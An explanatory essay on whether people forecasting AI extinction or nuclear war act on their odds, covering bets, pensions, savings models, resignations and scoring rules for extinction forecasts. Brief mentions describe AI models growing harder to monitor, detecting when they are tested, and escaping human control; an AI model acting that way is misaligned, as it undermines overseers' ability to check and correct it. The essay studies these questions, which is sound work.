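If money is equally useful before and after the date, preferring $5 now to $500 later makes sense only for someone at least 99% sure that they won't be around to use the $500. Even someone so short of cash that a dollar now is worth two dollars a few weeks later would have to be at least 98% sure. The offers were so lopsided that the followers' finances hardly mattered, whereas finances matter a lot in a prepaid bet at 2 to 1. The followers also never had to repay anything, so their choices didn't depend on whether they could borrow elsewhere or intended to default. They did have to trust the researchers to pay later, but so did the Adventists, who were willing to wait.

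Loyalty is harder to rule out. A follower with private doubts might have felt that accepting the $500 would betray the group, much as some sports fans turned down a free $5 bet against their team. The Adventists had no such loyalty to Camping's date, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the followers acted from belief or loyalty. Following Pascal's wager, Augenblick and his colleagues treat faith as something people can have reasons to want. On that view, someone might sincerely hold a belief because they expect a reward for holding it, with little regard for the evidence. Still, $500 is a lot to give up to keep up appearances, and the simplest explanation is that most of the followers believed what they said.

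They were also wrong. The experiment measured how sure they were that the world would end, and their certainty had no bearing on whether it would. If AI researchers passed a similar test, the result would likewise be evidence only of how sure they were.

That test would reveal little about most AI researchers, because they are much less certain of catastrophe and the dates they give are much further away. Suppose they are asked how much money in ten years they would accept in place of $100 today. At 2% real interest, as with a ten-year prepaid bet, a 10% chance of extinction by then should raise their answer only from about $122 to about $135. People's patience varies far more than that, so an experimenter couldn't tell whether someone who wanted $135 feared AI or just disliked waiting.

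### Who has stopped saving for retirement?

Some people who work on AI risk say they have changed their financial plans. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. He told The Atlantic that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, because "I just don't expect the world to be around" (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*).

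Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a reason that sounds similar but is mostly about automation. He expects that, "if we're around", everything will be fully automated by the time he could use retirement savings. Someone who thought extinction was impossible could give the same reason about automation, because if machines make everybody rich, there is little point in going without now to have more later.

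Automation could also be a reason to save more. If machines do all the work, Hendrycks won't have a salary, and his assets might be his only source of income. So his answer makes most sense if he expects the wealth from automation to be widely shared, or thinks there's a fair chance he won't be alive.

Wong was writing about the most alarmed people in the field, so these two cases don't show how common such decisions are. Forum comments about pensions have the same weakness, since people with unusual plans have more reason to post. The comments are also mixed. The commenter who gave the universe a 95% chance of disappearing overnight would still have planned for the 5% in which people need their pensions. A survey of a random sample of AI researchers would be much better evidence if it asked about their p(doom), savings, debts and plans to have children.

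It would also need a prediction to test. How much less should a sincere worrier save? Suppose a worker on $100,000 a year would put aside 15% for retirement if extinction were impossible. As before, assume that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the worker's wellbeing. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives until the worker retires, and let *w* be the weight the worker gives to spending in retirement compared with spending now. The best share of salary to save is then

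*ws*/(1 + *ws*).

Saving 15% when *s* is 1 implies that *w* is about 0.18. The rest follows from the worker's credence:

| Chance of extinction before retirement | Best share to save | Saved each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | $15,000 |
| 10% | 13.7% | $13,700 |
| 27% (10% a decade for 30 years) | 11.4% | $11,400 |
| 50% | 8.1% | $8,100 |
| 90% | 1.7% | $1,700 |
| 99% | 0.2% | $200 |

A worker with a 10% credence should save about $25 a week less. Other people wouldn't notice the difference, and the worker might not bother to change the standing order. Soares's decision to save nothing fits a credence of 90% or more much better than it fits Hubinger's figure.

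The model leaves out tax breaks and employers' contributions, which can make a pension worthwhile even for someone nearly certain of doom. Some American employers match each dollar an employee puts into a 401(k). An employee who contributes $1, leaves the job once the match is theirs to keep and pays the 10% penalty for early withdrawal still has $1.80 before income tax. A pessimist might turn down the match because they found saving for old age absurd or wanted to make a point, but they would lose money by doing so.

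### Does a normal life show disbelief?

The blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) argues that people who worry about AI catastrophe do not truly believe in it. Its author says that they all live as they did five, ten or twenty years ago. He makes the same argument about heaven. He has had moments of ecstasy, and if he really believed that death would feel like that forever, he would look forward to dying.

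Some people who predict catastrophe do act on their predictions. Soares has stopped paying into his pension, and Colbourn has promised to pay €20,000 if he is wrong. Among religious believers, Camping's followers gave up hundreds of dollars because they believed his date for the end of the world. But if most people who predict disaster live normally, that could still be evidence about what most of them believe.

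The strength of this evidence depends on how differently sincere and insincere people would behave. Suppose an onlooker thinks a worrier is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, then learns that the worrier pays into a pension. If the worrier claims a 10% risk, perhaps 90% of sincere people and 95% of insincere people would pay in, so the onlooker's confidence that the worrier is sincere should fall from 50% to about 49%. If the worrier claims to be 90% sure that everyone will be dead by 2030, perhaps only 20% of sincere people would pay in, compared with the same 95% of insincere people, and the onlooker's confidence should fall to about 17%. These percentages are guesses, but a wide range of other guesses would also produce a larger fall in the second case.

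Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that the researchers are sincere but argues that they have trouble convincing anyone of it because they sound too calm. Hubinger announced a risk of human extinction in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact about his colleagues. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote in a long and careful post that there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year, because people would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting damage. Wennerberg says that he, like most people, would be frantic if he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year.

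Shlegeris's 20% should have a visible effect on spending. Suppose someone plans to spend $80,000 a year for 40 years, then learns that there is a 20% chance the world will end at the end of this year. Under the same assumption about wellbeing, and ignoring interest, their best plan is to spend about $99,000 this year and slightly under $80,000 a year afterwards. The extra $19,000 would pay for a good holiday, which friends might notice. But Shlegeris's 20% also covers major wars and other disasters with survivors, and in those cases the savings could be extremely useful.

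But Wennerberg is mainly talking about fear, and his intuition seems less reliable there. An American aged 60 has about a 10% to 15% chance of dying before 70. Most 60-year-olds roughly know the odds, yet they book holidays and go to work, and nobody concludes from this that they don't believe they could die.

Extinction would also kill the worriers' children, and parents who learned that a child had a 10% chance of dying within ten years probably wouldn't stay calm. But they wouldn't cash in the child's college fund either. They would look for a treatment, pester specialists and perhaps change jobs to have more time for it. If that comparison is right, it would be better to look at what worriers have done to make the disaster less likely than at their pensions.

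Many of the people best known for worrying about AI catastrophe have changed their lives a great deal. Yudkowsky has been publishing warnings since at least 2008, as Goedecke notes, and has made the subject his career. Members of the protest group Stop AI have gone further. According to Wennerberg, some have been arrested after chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland to campaign. He thinks no one would accuse them of pretending, though people might well call them mad.

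Wennerberg also suspects that people are drawn to the idea of an apocalypse partly because they enjoy it. He writes that an apocalypse offers glory and a starring role, and that this might explain why the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a plan to build superintelligence slowly and carefully over a plan never to build it. The group says that never building it is unrealistic. Its members may also want the benefits of superintelligence, which would explain their preference even if they don't enjoy the prospect of doom. Wennerberg offers no evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

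### Living with a fatal diagnosis

Huntington's disease provides better evidence of how people respond to a serious chance of an early death. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Symptoms usually begin in middle age, and death follows ten to twenty years later. A genetic test shows with near certainty whether someone has inherited it, but few people at risk take the test.

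The economist Emily Oster and the neurologists Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey published two studies of such families in 2013. In one, people at risk who had not taken the test made decisions about saving, work and having children much as if they didn't have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. In the other, those who learned they carried the gene completed less education and job training than those who learned they didn't.

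So people do change long-term plans when they are sure of an early death, as one would expect from the saving table. A large but uncertain risk had much less effect than it should have. At 50%, the worker in the table would cut saving by nearly half, but the untested people apparently made little such change. From their behaviour, one would have inferred a risk close to zero.

This gives the worriers only limited support, because the untested people also gave optimistic estimates of their own risk. They had talked themselves into a number below 50%, perhaps so that they could enjoy looking forward to the future. They were not saying 50% and living as if it were 0%. A critic could say that people who live normally while predicting doom have also privately talked themselves into a lower number. The worriers could answer that they bring up the danger constantly, whereas the untested people avoided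 the subject. Someone who needed to forget about a danger seems unlikely to spend every working day on it.

The public may be closer to the untested families. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. The article treats it as a puzzle that most people agree AI may destroy humanity but still use it for everyday tasks such as drafting emails.

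It is easy to explain why people who expect catastrophe still use chatbots, because one person giving them up makes no detectable difference to the risk. There is more reason to doubt the 53%. People face no penalty for telling a pollster that something is "somewhat likely", and in the experiments on political surveys, many gave confident answers when they knew they didn't know. The question, as the article describes it, also didn't include a date, and someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2150 has no reason to stop paying into a pension.

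A vague fear can still affect what people think governments should do. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports on surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the American national sample said that the world would end within their lifetime. The psychologists who ran the surveys found that such beliefs were strongly linked to how Americans perceive and respond to global risks. These are links between questionnaire answers, and nobody checked how respondents managed their money. But people who live normally may still believe that the end is coming. It seems more likely that they have no date for it and see nothing in particular to do about it than that nearly a third of Americans are wrong about their own beliefs.

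### Walking away from the shares

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looks like the kind of sacrifice that critics ask for. He said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told the BBC that unless AI development slows down there is "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" (quoted in LaBossiere, 2026, *Will AI Kill Us All?*).

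Coxon hadn't yet earned any equity in Anthropic when he left, although news reports said that he had given his up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the company's employees must stay for six months before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and Coxon left after four. He therefore gave up the chance to earn shares by working for two more months, shortly before the company's planned share sale. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

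That decision probably cost Coxon a lot of money, and it is a good answer to the accusation that he stands to profit from his warnings. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Researchers who resigned from other companies over safety had mostly worked there for years, and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon did gain an audience, since his announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. A campaigner might value that as much as a lot of stock. Publicity therefore weakens his decision as evidence, as it does small bets, but by less because he gave up more.

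It is much less clear that Coxon's departure shows he thinks extinction is likely. Suppose his shares would have been worth $1 million to him if humanity survived, and nothing otherwise. Leaving cost him $900,000 on average if he puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but only $100,000 if he puts it at 90%. A pessimist who could have sold the shares and spent the money before the end would have given up more than $100,000, but it still costs people less to give up future wealth the more certain they are of doom.

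His stated reasons were mostly about how the companies behave. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He was also troubled that models had become harder to monitor and often detect when someone is testing them. Someone who thought it wrong to help gamble with other people's lives could resign for those reasons whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or 2%. So his resignation is good evidence that he was seriously worried, but little evidence of how likely he thought catastrophe was.

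### Why the others stay

Some of Coxon's former colleagues say they share his fears but still work at Anthropic. Goedecke says such people usually argue that AI that could end humanity could also save it, and that somebody will build it whatever they do. Many of them also expect the first superintelligence to stop every rival project, so they think it matters enormously whether the first builder is careful. Goedecke mentions Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who joined OpenAI in 2026 and gave as his reason a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Coxon also cited the danger from AI as his reason for leaving Anthropic.

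A researcher who joins an AI company could lower or raise the risk of extinction. Suppose the researcher thinks that risk is 8% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careless one does. If joining the careful company makes it one percentage point more likely to win, the researcher lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves an average of 1.6 million lives. But if the researcher's work also speeds up the race and adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk, joining does more harm than good. The decision depends on these small, unmeasurable effects, so an onlooker can learn almost nothing from it about whether the researcher puts the overall risk at 10% or 1%.

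The argument is also convenient for anyone whose salary depends on accepting it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, treats AI executives as a stranger case than self-deceiving scientists such as Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and convinced himself it was safe. Several AI executives admit the danger and carry on. Sam Altman, for example, wrote shortly before he co-founded OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

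LaBossiere suggests that companies have a commercial motive to issue such warnings, because frightened governments may write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies by citing people who have no company to protect. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

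That is a good answer to the charge of a corporate plot, but it widens the question about conduct. The respondents had all presented papers at major AI conferences, and most presumably went on to write more. Some may think their own work is harmless, or that one paper more or less makes no difference. Others may never have connected the number they gave in a survey with their daily work.

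## What did people who expected nuclear war do about it?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also kept working on it even though some of them had feared it might destroy the world. Unlike AI researchers, they had a theory that let them calculate the risk. They also bet on their first test, code-named Trinity, which took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

### The Trinity wagers

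Edward Teller warned at a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the explosion made enough of them fuse, their heat might ignite the air around them, and the fire could spread around the planet. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a more detailed calculation at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, and agreed.

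Bethe remembered settling the question quickly. But according to CNM's *Testing the Bomb*, a college history text, several teams worked on it during 1943 and 1944 and still had not satisfied everyone by the autumn of 1944. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, recalled that "we all put our faith in Bethe".

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had decided to stop the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 deaths on average. The 10% that Hubinger says he would exceed is more than 30,000 times higher. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck gave a different number, reporting that Compton had calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all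 of igniting the atmosphere.

A tiny calculated risk also depends on the calculation being right. Suppose a physicist in 1945 thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that Bethe had made a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if he had. That possibility alone would put the risk at 1 in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit.

Before the test, senior scientists each put a dollar into a pool on the size of the explosion. Teller guessed the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, only 300, according to Science Musings (1992). I. I. Rabi won with 18,000 tons, as Futility Closet's *Hooray* (2006) reports. The bet was easy to settle because the scientists could measure the explosion and expected to survive it.

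Oppenheimer also bet ten dollars against a month of George Kistiakowsky's pay that the bomb would not work at all, according to *The Trinity Test*. If Kistiakowsky earned $500 a month, the odds were 50 to 1, and Oppenheimer had to think failure only 2% likely to expect to break even. He could have been nearly certain the bomb would work and still liked the bet, especially if he wanted some consolation in case years of work failed.

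Enrico Fermi invited bets on whether the atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled being "a bit annoyed" by this. Slashdot reproduces Groves's words from an oral history by Garrett Graff. Hans Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe ignition was possible and was trying to relieve the tension. Bethe thought a few people might have accepted the bet.

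A note by James Conant, the president of Harvard, quoted in PeaceVoice's *Trinity Bomb Test*, is better evidence that it was a joke. Conant watched the test and wrote the next day that people had "jokingly referred to" ignition a few minutes before the explosion. Bethe was speaking 46 years later, after a long public argument about whether the test had been reckless.

The joke depends on the same problem as a bet on extinction from AI, that nobody would be left to pay or collect, although relatives in other states could have collected if only New Mexico had burned. The side a physicist chose would therefore have revealed little about how frightened they were.

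The reactions to the flash were more revealing. It was longer and brighter than Conant had expected, and he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The physicist Emilio Segrè describes feeling the same terror in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never occurred to him. He was worried that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Conant and Segrè may have accepted the calculation and still been terrified for a moment, so their fear isn't good evidence that they had privately thought the risk was high.

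### Ellsberg's pension

In the late 1950s, the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg, who also devised the urn experiment on unknown odds, joined RAND, a think tank that worked closely with the Pentagon. A New York Magazine profile excerpted by Bunk reports, from Ellsberg's memoir, that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because he was very sceptical that he and his colleagues would succeed in saving the world. People sometimes say the same of his colleagues, but the profile supports it only for Ellsberg.

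Ellsberg was in his late twenties, about 37 years from turning 65. In the savings model used for AI researchers, a worker saves almost nothing only if he puts the chance of catastrophe before retirement at roughly 90% or more. For Ellsberg, that would have meant expecting about a 6% chance of a fatal war each year. At 2% a year, the chance over 37 years is about 53%, and the worker should still save about half as much as usual. Ellsberg may not have calculated anything, and plenty of people in their twenties neglect their pensions without expecting a war.

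Ellsberg, who lived to be 92, seems to have made this decision sincerely, since he gave up money and had no audience at the time. But his fears were based partly on bad information. In the interview *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he says Air Force intelligence had told RAND's analysts that the Soviet Union was building hundreds and eventually thousands of intercontinental missiles. In August 1961 the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and missiles, put the number at 1,000. A month later Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four.

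### One in a thousand or one in ten

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Ellsberg flew to Washington to help. At first he thought war was very unlikely, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was badly outgunned and would have to back down. According to The New York Review of Books, his friend Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, put the chance of war at one in a thousand and guessed that President Kennedy's top advisers were putting it at one in a hundred. The day after the crisis ended, Rowen told Ellsberg that Paul Nitze, one of those advisers, had put it at one in ten and considered himself the optimist of the group.

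Kennedy's estimate was higher. Theodore Sorensen, his adviser and speechwriter, wrote in a 1965 biography that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Nitze and Kennedy both gave their numbers after the danger had passed, when relief might have made it seem greater, or a high number could have made the outcome look more impressive. But Nitze gave his privately to a colleague, so he had less to gain from exaggerating than someone who posts a p(doom) on X.

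Ellsberg was shocked that decent people had chosen a course they thought had a one in ten chance of killing hundreds of millions. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told Kennedy that he saw no military problem in the missiles, only a domestic political one. If Nitze meant what he said, officials believed in a 10% risk of catastrophe and carried on, which critics of AI researchers often assume nobody could do. The officials may have thought that leaving the missiles in place was dangerous too. In that case, they would have believed their choice added less than ten percentage points to the risk.

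In December 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that unless governments restricted nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. A defender could argue that the condition for his prediction wasn't fully met, because governments agreed to some limits during that decade, including a partial ban on testing in 1963, though these left thousands of weapons ready to fire.

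### How little survival proves

Hellman, in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, called for a way of thinking based on the equations that govern survival in the nuclear age. The simplest one multiplies the chances of getting through each year. With a 2% risk of nuclear war every year, the chance of forty years without one is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45.

If the risk of nuclear war had been 2% a year throughout the Cold War, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 40%. Decades of peace therefore don't prove that the people who worried were wrong.

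Take an onlooker who, as in the earlier AI example, is evenly split between a forecaster's probability *P* and practically no risk. If the event doesn't happen, their confidence in *P* should fall from 50% to

(1 − *P*) / (2 − *P*).

Here is the result for the nuclear forecasts, treating Snow's "certainty" as 99%:

| Forecast | Probability | Confidence in it after survival |
|---|---|---|
| Snow: a bomb goes off within ten years | 99% | 1% |
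| A 2% yearly risk of war for forty years | 55% | 31% |
| Kennedy: war over Cuba, upper figure | 50% | 33% |
| Kennedy: war over Cuba, lower figure | 33% | 40% |
| Nitze: war over Cuba | 10% | 47% |
| Rowen: war over Cuba | 0.1% | 49.97% |

Only Snow's forecast did badly. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis is only weak evidence about whether Nitze's or Rowen's estimate was better, although one was a hundred times the other.

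Information that came out later is more useful for judging between them. The New York Review of Books reports that American intelligence thought there were 7,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 42,000. The troops had more than a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, and their local commanders had authority to use them against an invasion. Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and twice their commanders mistook American practice depth charges for a real attack. These facts make one in a thousand look much too low, though they don't give an exact probability. Rowen had reasoned that Khrushchev wouldn't start a war he would lose, but had left out the ways a war could start without Khrushchev wanting it.

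Near misses of this kind could also be evidence about the risk from AI. If humanity survives the next decade, people will learn more about Hubinger's estimate from how often AI systems escaped human control, and how they were stopped, than from the survival itself.

### When a number is also a weapon

People had reasons to state high or low odds of nuclear war that had little to do with what they believed. Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that Air Force intelligence was biased towards finding a strong enemy, because a strong enemy justified bigger budgets, more bases and more promotions. He was by then a committed critic of the Air Force, but something has to explain the gap between the estimated 1,000 missiles and the actual four. The young analysts at RAND believed the inflated estimates and planned around them. An exaggeration that served the Air Force's interests could therefore become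 someone else's sincere fear, and a bet with that person would not have revealed any dishonesty.

Deterrence gave leaders another reason to misstate the risk of war. Ellsberg thinks West Berlin, deep inside Soviet-controlled territory, stayed out of Soviet hands only because the United States might have blown up the world over it. The Soviets had to think this was possible, though they didn't have to be certain of it. An American president therefore gained if Moscow overestimated the chance of war, and could also gain if American voters underestimated it. In the late 1950s Khrushchev threatened London and Paris with missiles that, according to Ellsberg, he didn't yet have.

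Campaigners wanted people to be alarmed enough to demand disarmament. Snow's prediction was part of an argument for restricting the weapons, and a less alarming one would have been less persuasive. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' editors had the same incentive when they set the "doomsday clock", whose distance from midnight showed how likely they thought a nuclear conflict was. AI companies and campaigners are similarly tempted to exaggerate, although a company has a less obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of its own product than an air force has to exaggerate the enemy's missiles.

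### The public's odds and the public's behaviour

Most people had no budget to defend or campaign to run. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of them in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and those in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Combining these estimates, Fiske says people gave themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

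Yet they rarely worried about it, and Fiske writes that "most people do nothing". They didn't write to politicians, sign petitions or give money to the relevant organisations. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but telling a pollster so takes little effort. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who believed she had a one in three chance of dying, thought she couldn't change those odds and went on with her normal life. There was no evidence that people expected political action to make any difference, and they rarely did more than vote on other issues either. Their inaction is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't believe the odds they gave.

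Surveys differ on how likely the public thought war was. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992) cites a Gallup poll from the end of 1983 in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 only 29% did. Fiske, however, concluded that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely over ten years. The questions differed, but most Americans also believed that any major war would be nuclear, so the two results are hard to reconcile. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* finds that fear of a world war rose during crises and fell in calm periods, which suggests that many people were reacting to the news more than reporting a settled estimate.

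### Did fear of war reduce saving?

A country that becomes more afraid of nuclear war should save less, for the same reason that a worried worker should. The economist Joel Slemrod (1986) tested this on the postwar United States by adding a measure of the perceived threat, such as the setting of the doomsday clock, to a standard equation for predicting national saving. He later wrote that the American evidence suggested that fear did reduce saving.

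The clock is a doubtful measure of public fear because a few editors set it. They left it unchanged during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended within two weeks. The threat of nuclear war also changed greatly only a few times in any single country's history, and inflation, taxes and pensions changed over the same years.

Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984, holding other influences on saving constant. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. The United States fits this pattern. Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialised world, according to a grant summary on Grantome.

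An effect of 4.1 points is suspiciously large. Suppose everyone has the same income and saves 15% of it, and a tenth of the population comes to believe that war is likely. If those people stop saving, the national rate falls by only 1.5 points. To lower it by 4.1 points, each of them would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, which means spending 26% more than they earned. In the savings model, someone whose estimated chance of an early death rises from zero to 50% cuts saving by about 7% of income. If a tenth of the population did this, the national rate would fall by 0.7 points.

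The number of people who call war likely could also indicate how worried everyone else is, which would spread the effect over more people. But much of the correlation seems more likely to come from other differences between countries. With only 19 countries, one or two unusual cases can change the result a great deal. Such a large effect also doesn't fit what happened later in the United States, where fear of war fell sharply between 1983 and 1989 but the personal saving rate fell too.

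Russett and Slemrod avoided the problem of comparing countries by using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also had smaller changes in saving and less ambitious plans to save. These links remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

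This is better evidence, but it still doesn't show that fear caused people to save less. Fiske cites research linking nuclear anxiety to low self-esteem, drug use and a perceived lack of social support, any of which could also make saving harder. Controls for these factors help only as far as the survey measured them well. Iraq also invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession between the two surveys, giving people new reasons to worry about both war and money.

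If the link between fear of nuclear war and lower saving is real, that fear affected saving more than the risk of Huntington's disease apparently did among people who had not taken the genetic test. It is therefore reasonable to look for a similar pattern among people worried about AI. A study would need a large sample to find it, because the savings model predicts that people who see a 10% chance of catastrophe will save only slightly less.

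### Share prices during the Cuban crisis

Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba on television on the evening of 22 October 1962. The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by just under 2%. On 24 October it rose by more than 3%, four days before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

A 2% fall in share prices could reflect a small fear of a limited war, a larger fear of a total one, or both, so it doesn't show that investors thought nuclear war was very unlikely. If they had seen a 10% chance of a war that would halve the value of shares for the survivors, prices should have fallen by about 5%. But, as with extinction from AI, fear of dying in the war was no reason to prefer cash to shares. Investors also lacked the information Kennedy's advisers had, and even those advisers didn't know about the short-range nuclear weapons in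 Cuba.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that nuclear weapons could destroy a city, so people who gave different odds of nuclear war disagreed mainly about what leaders, officers and warning systems would do. People who give different odds of existential catastrophe from AI also disagree about whether anyone can build a system capable of killing everyone, and how it would do so. Nuclear pessimists could therefore point to evidence that optimists accepted. A low estimate of the odds of nuclear war was also easier to interpret than a low estimate of AI risk, because it did not reflect doubt about whether the weapons worked.

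The nuclear numbers were also mostly about war rather than extinction. Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would starve nearly everyone, but that perhaps 1% of humanity, or about 70 million people, would survive. That would still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never rebuild. Far more people would have survived most of the nuclear wars imagined in 1962, and some of them could have settled a bet.

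Ordinary citizens could reasonably feel that nothing they did would affect the chance of war. AI researchers have less of an excuse because they build the systems they are worried about, as did the engineers who worked on nuclear weapons. One of those engineers, Ellsberg's father, resigned in 1949 from the best job he had ever had because he wanted no part in building a bomb a thousand times more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He kept the reason from his family until 1978 because the work was secret and they had no clearance. Nobody could accuse him of seeking attention, as critics could with Coxon, but he resigned for moral reasons, so his resignation too is little evidence of how likely he thought war was.

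## Can forecasts of extinction be rewarded without a bet?

Forecasting tournaments ask people directly for their odds and pay them according to their accuracy. Forecasters don't need savings, a loan or someone to bet against. Someone who resigns from a weapons programme or stops paying into a pension may be sincerely worried, but onlookers still have to guess that person's odds.

Organisers encourage honest answers with a proper scoring rule, a way of rewarding forecasts under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their credence. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and falls further below zero the less likely they had thought the outcome was. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a storm will close the local airport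 this month. If they report a probability *q*, their expected score is

0.1 × ln(*q*) + 0.9 × ln(1 − *q*).

A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and reports 10% has an expected score of −0.325. Reporting 25% lowers it to −0.398, and reporting 1% lowers it to −0.470. Honesty is also best for any other credence *p*, because the expected score changes with the reported probability *q* at the rate *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

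### A score only survivors receive

If the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2036, nobody will be alive to receive the score for a correct warning. The first half of the sum disappears, which leaves

(1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*).

This is highest when *q* is zero, whatever *p* is. Here is how the two questions compare for a forecaster whose credence is 10% in both cases:

| Reported probability | Expected score, storm | Expected score, extinction |
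|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.398 | −0.259 |
| 10% | −0.325 | −0.095 |
| 5% | −0.346 | −0.046 |
| 1% | −0.470 | −0.009 |
| 0% | Unlimited loss | 0 |

Someone who is 90% sure of extinction should also report zero if they care only about the score, because they will be scored only if extinction does not happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, considers this method unsatisfactory for forecasts that everyone will die.

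An organiser could pay first, as in a prepaid bet. For example, a forecaster who reports *q* could receive $100 × (*q* − *q*²/2) now and return $100 × *q* if humanity survives to the deadline. Ignoring interest, forecasters again do best by reporting their true credence. Someone with a credence of 10% receives $9.50 and returns $9 on average, for an expected gain of 50 cents, more than any other report would bring. But if they can earn 2% real interest for ten years, they do best by reporting about 26%. The organiser could charge interest, but would have to know what rate each forecaster can earn.

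Public forecasting sites have the same problem. Metaculus, where users earn points for accuracy, and Manifold both host questions on human extinction. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule, so when such a question closes, a user who said 1% will always outscore one who said 10%. Since the points are worth little, many users probably answer honestly anyway, but the points don't give them a reason to.

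On Manifold, a "yes" share in extinction can never pay its owner. A trader can profit from one only by selling it to someone who is more frightened or more eager to make a point. That should push the price towards zero, but traders who are sure of survival have little reason to push it all the way. If they can make 2% a year on other questions, they should pay at most about 92 units of play money for a "no" share that pays 100 in four years. The "yes" price could then stay at 8% even if every trader were certain that humanity would survive. The price is therefore a poor guide to what traders believe, and it can be too high or too low.

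### Predicting other forecasters

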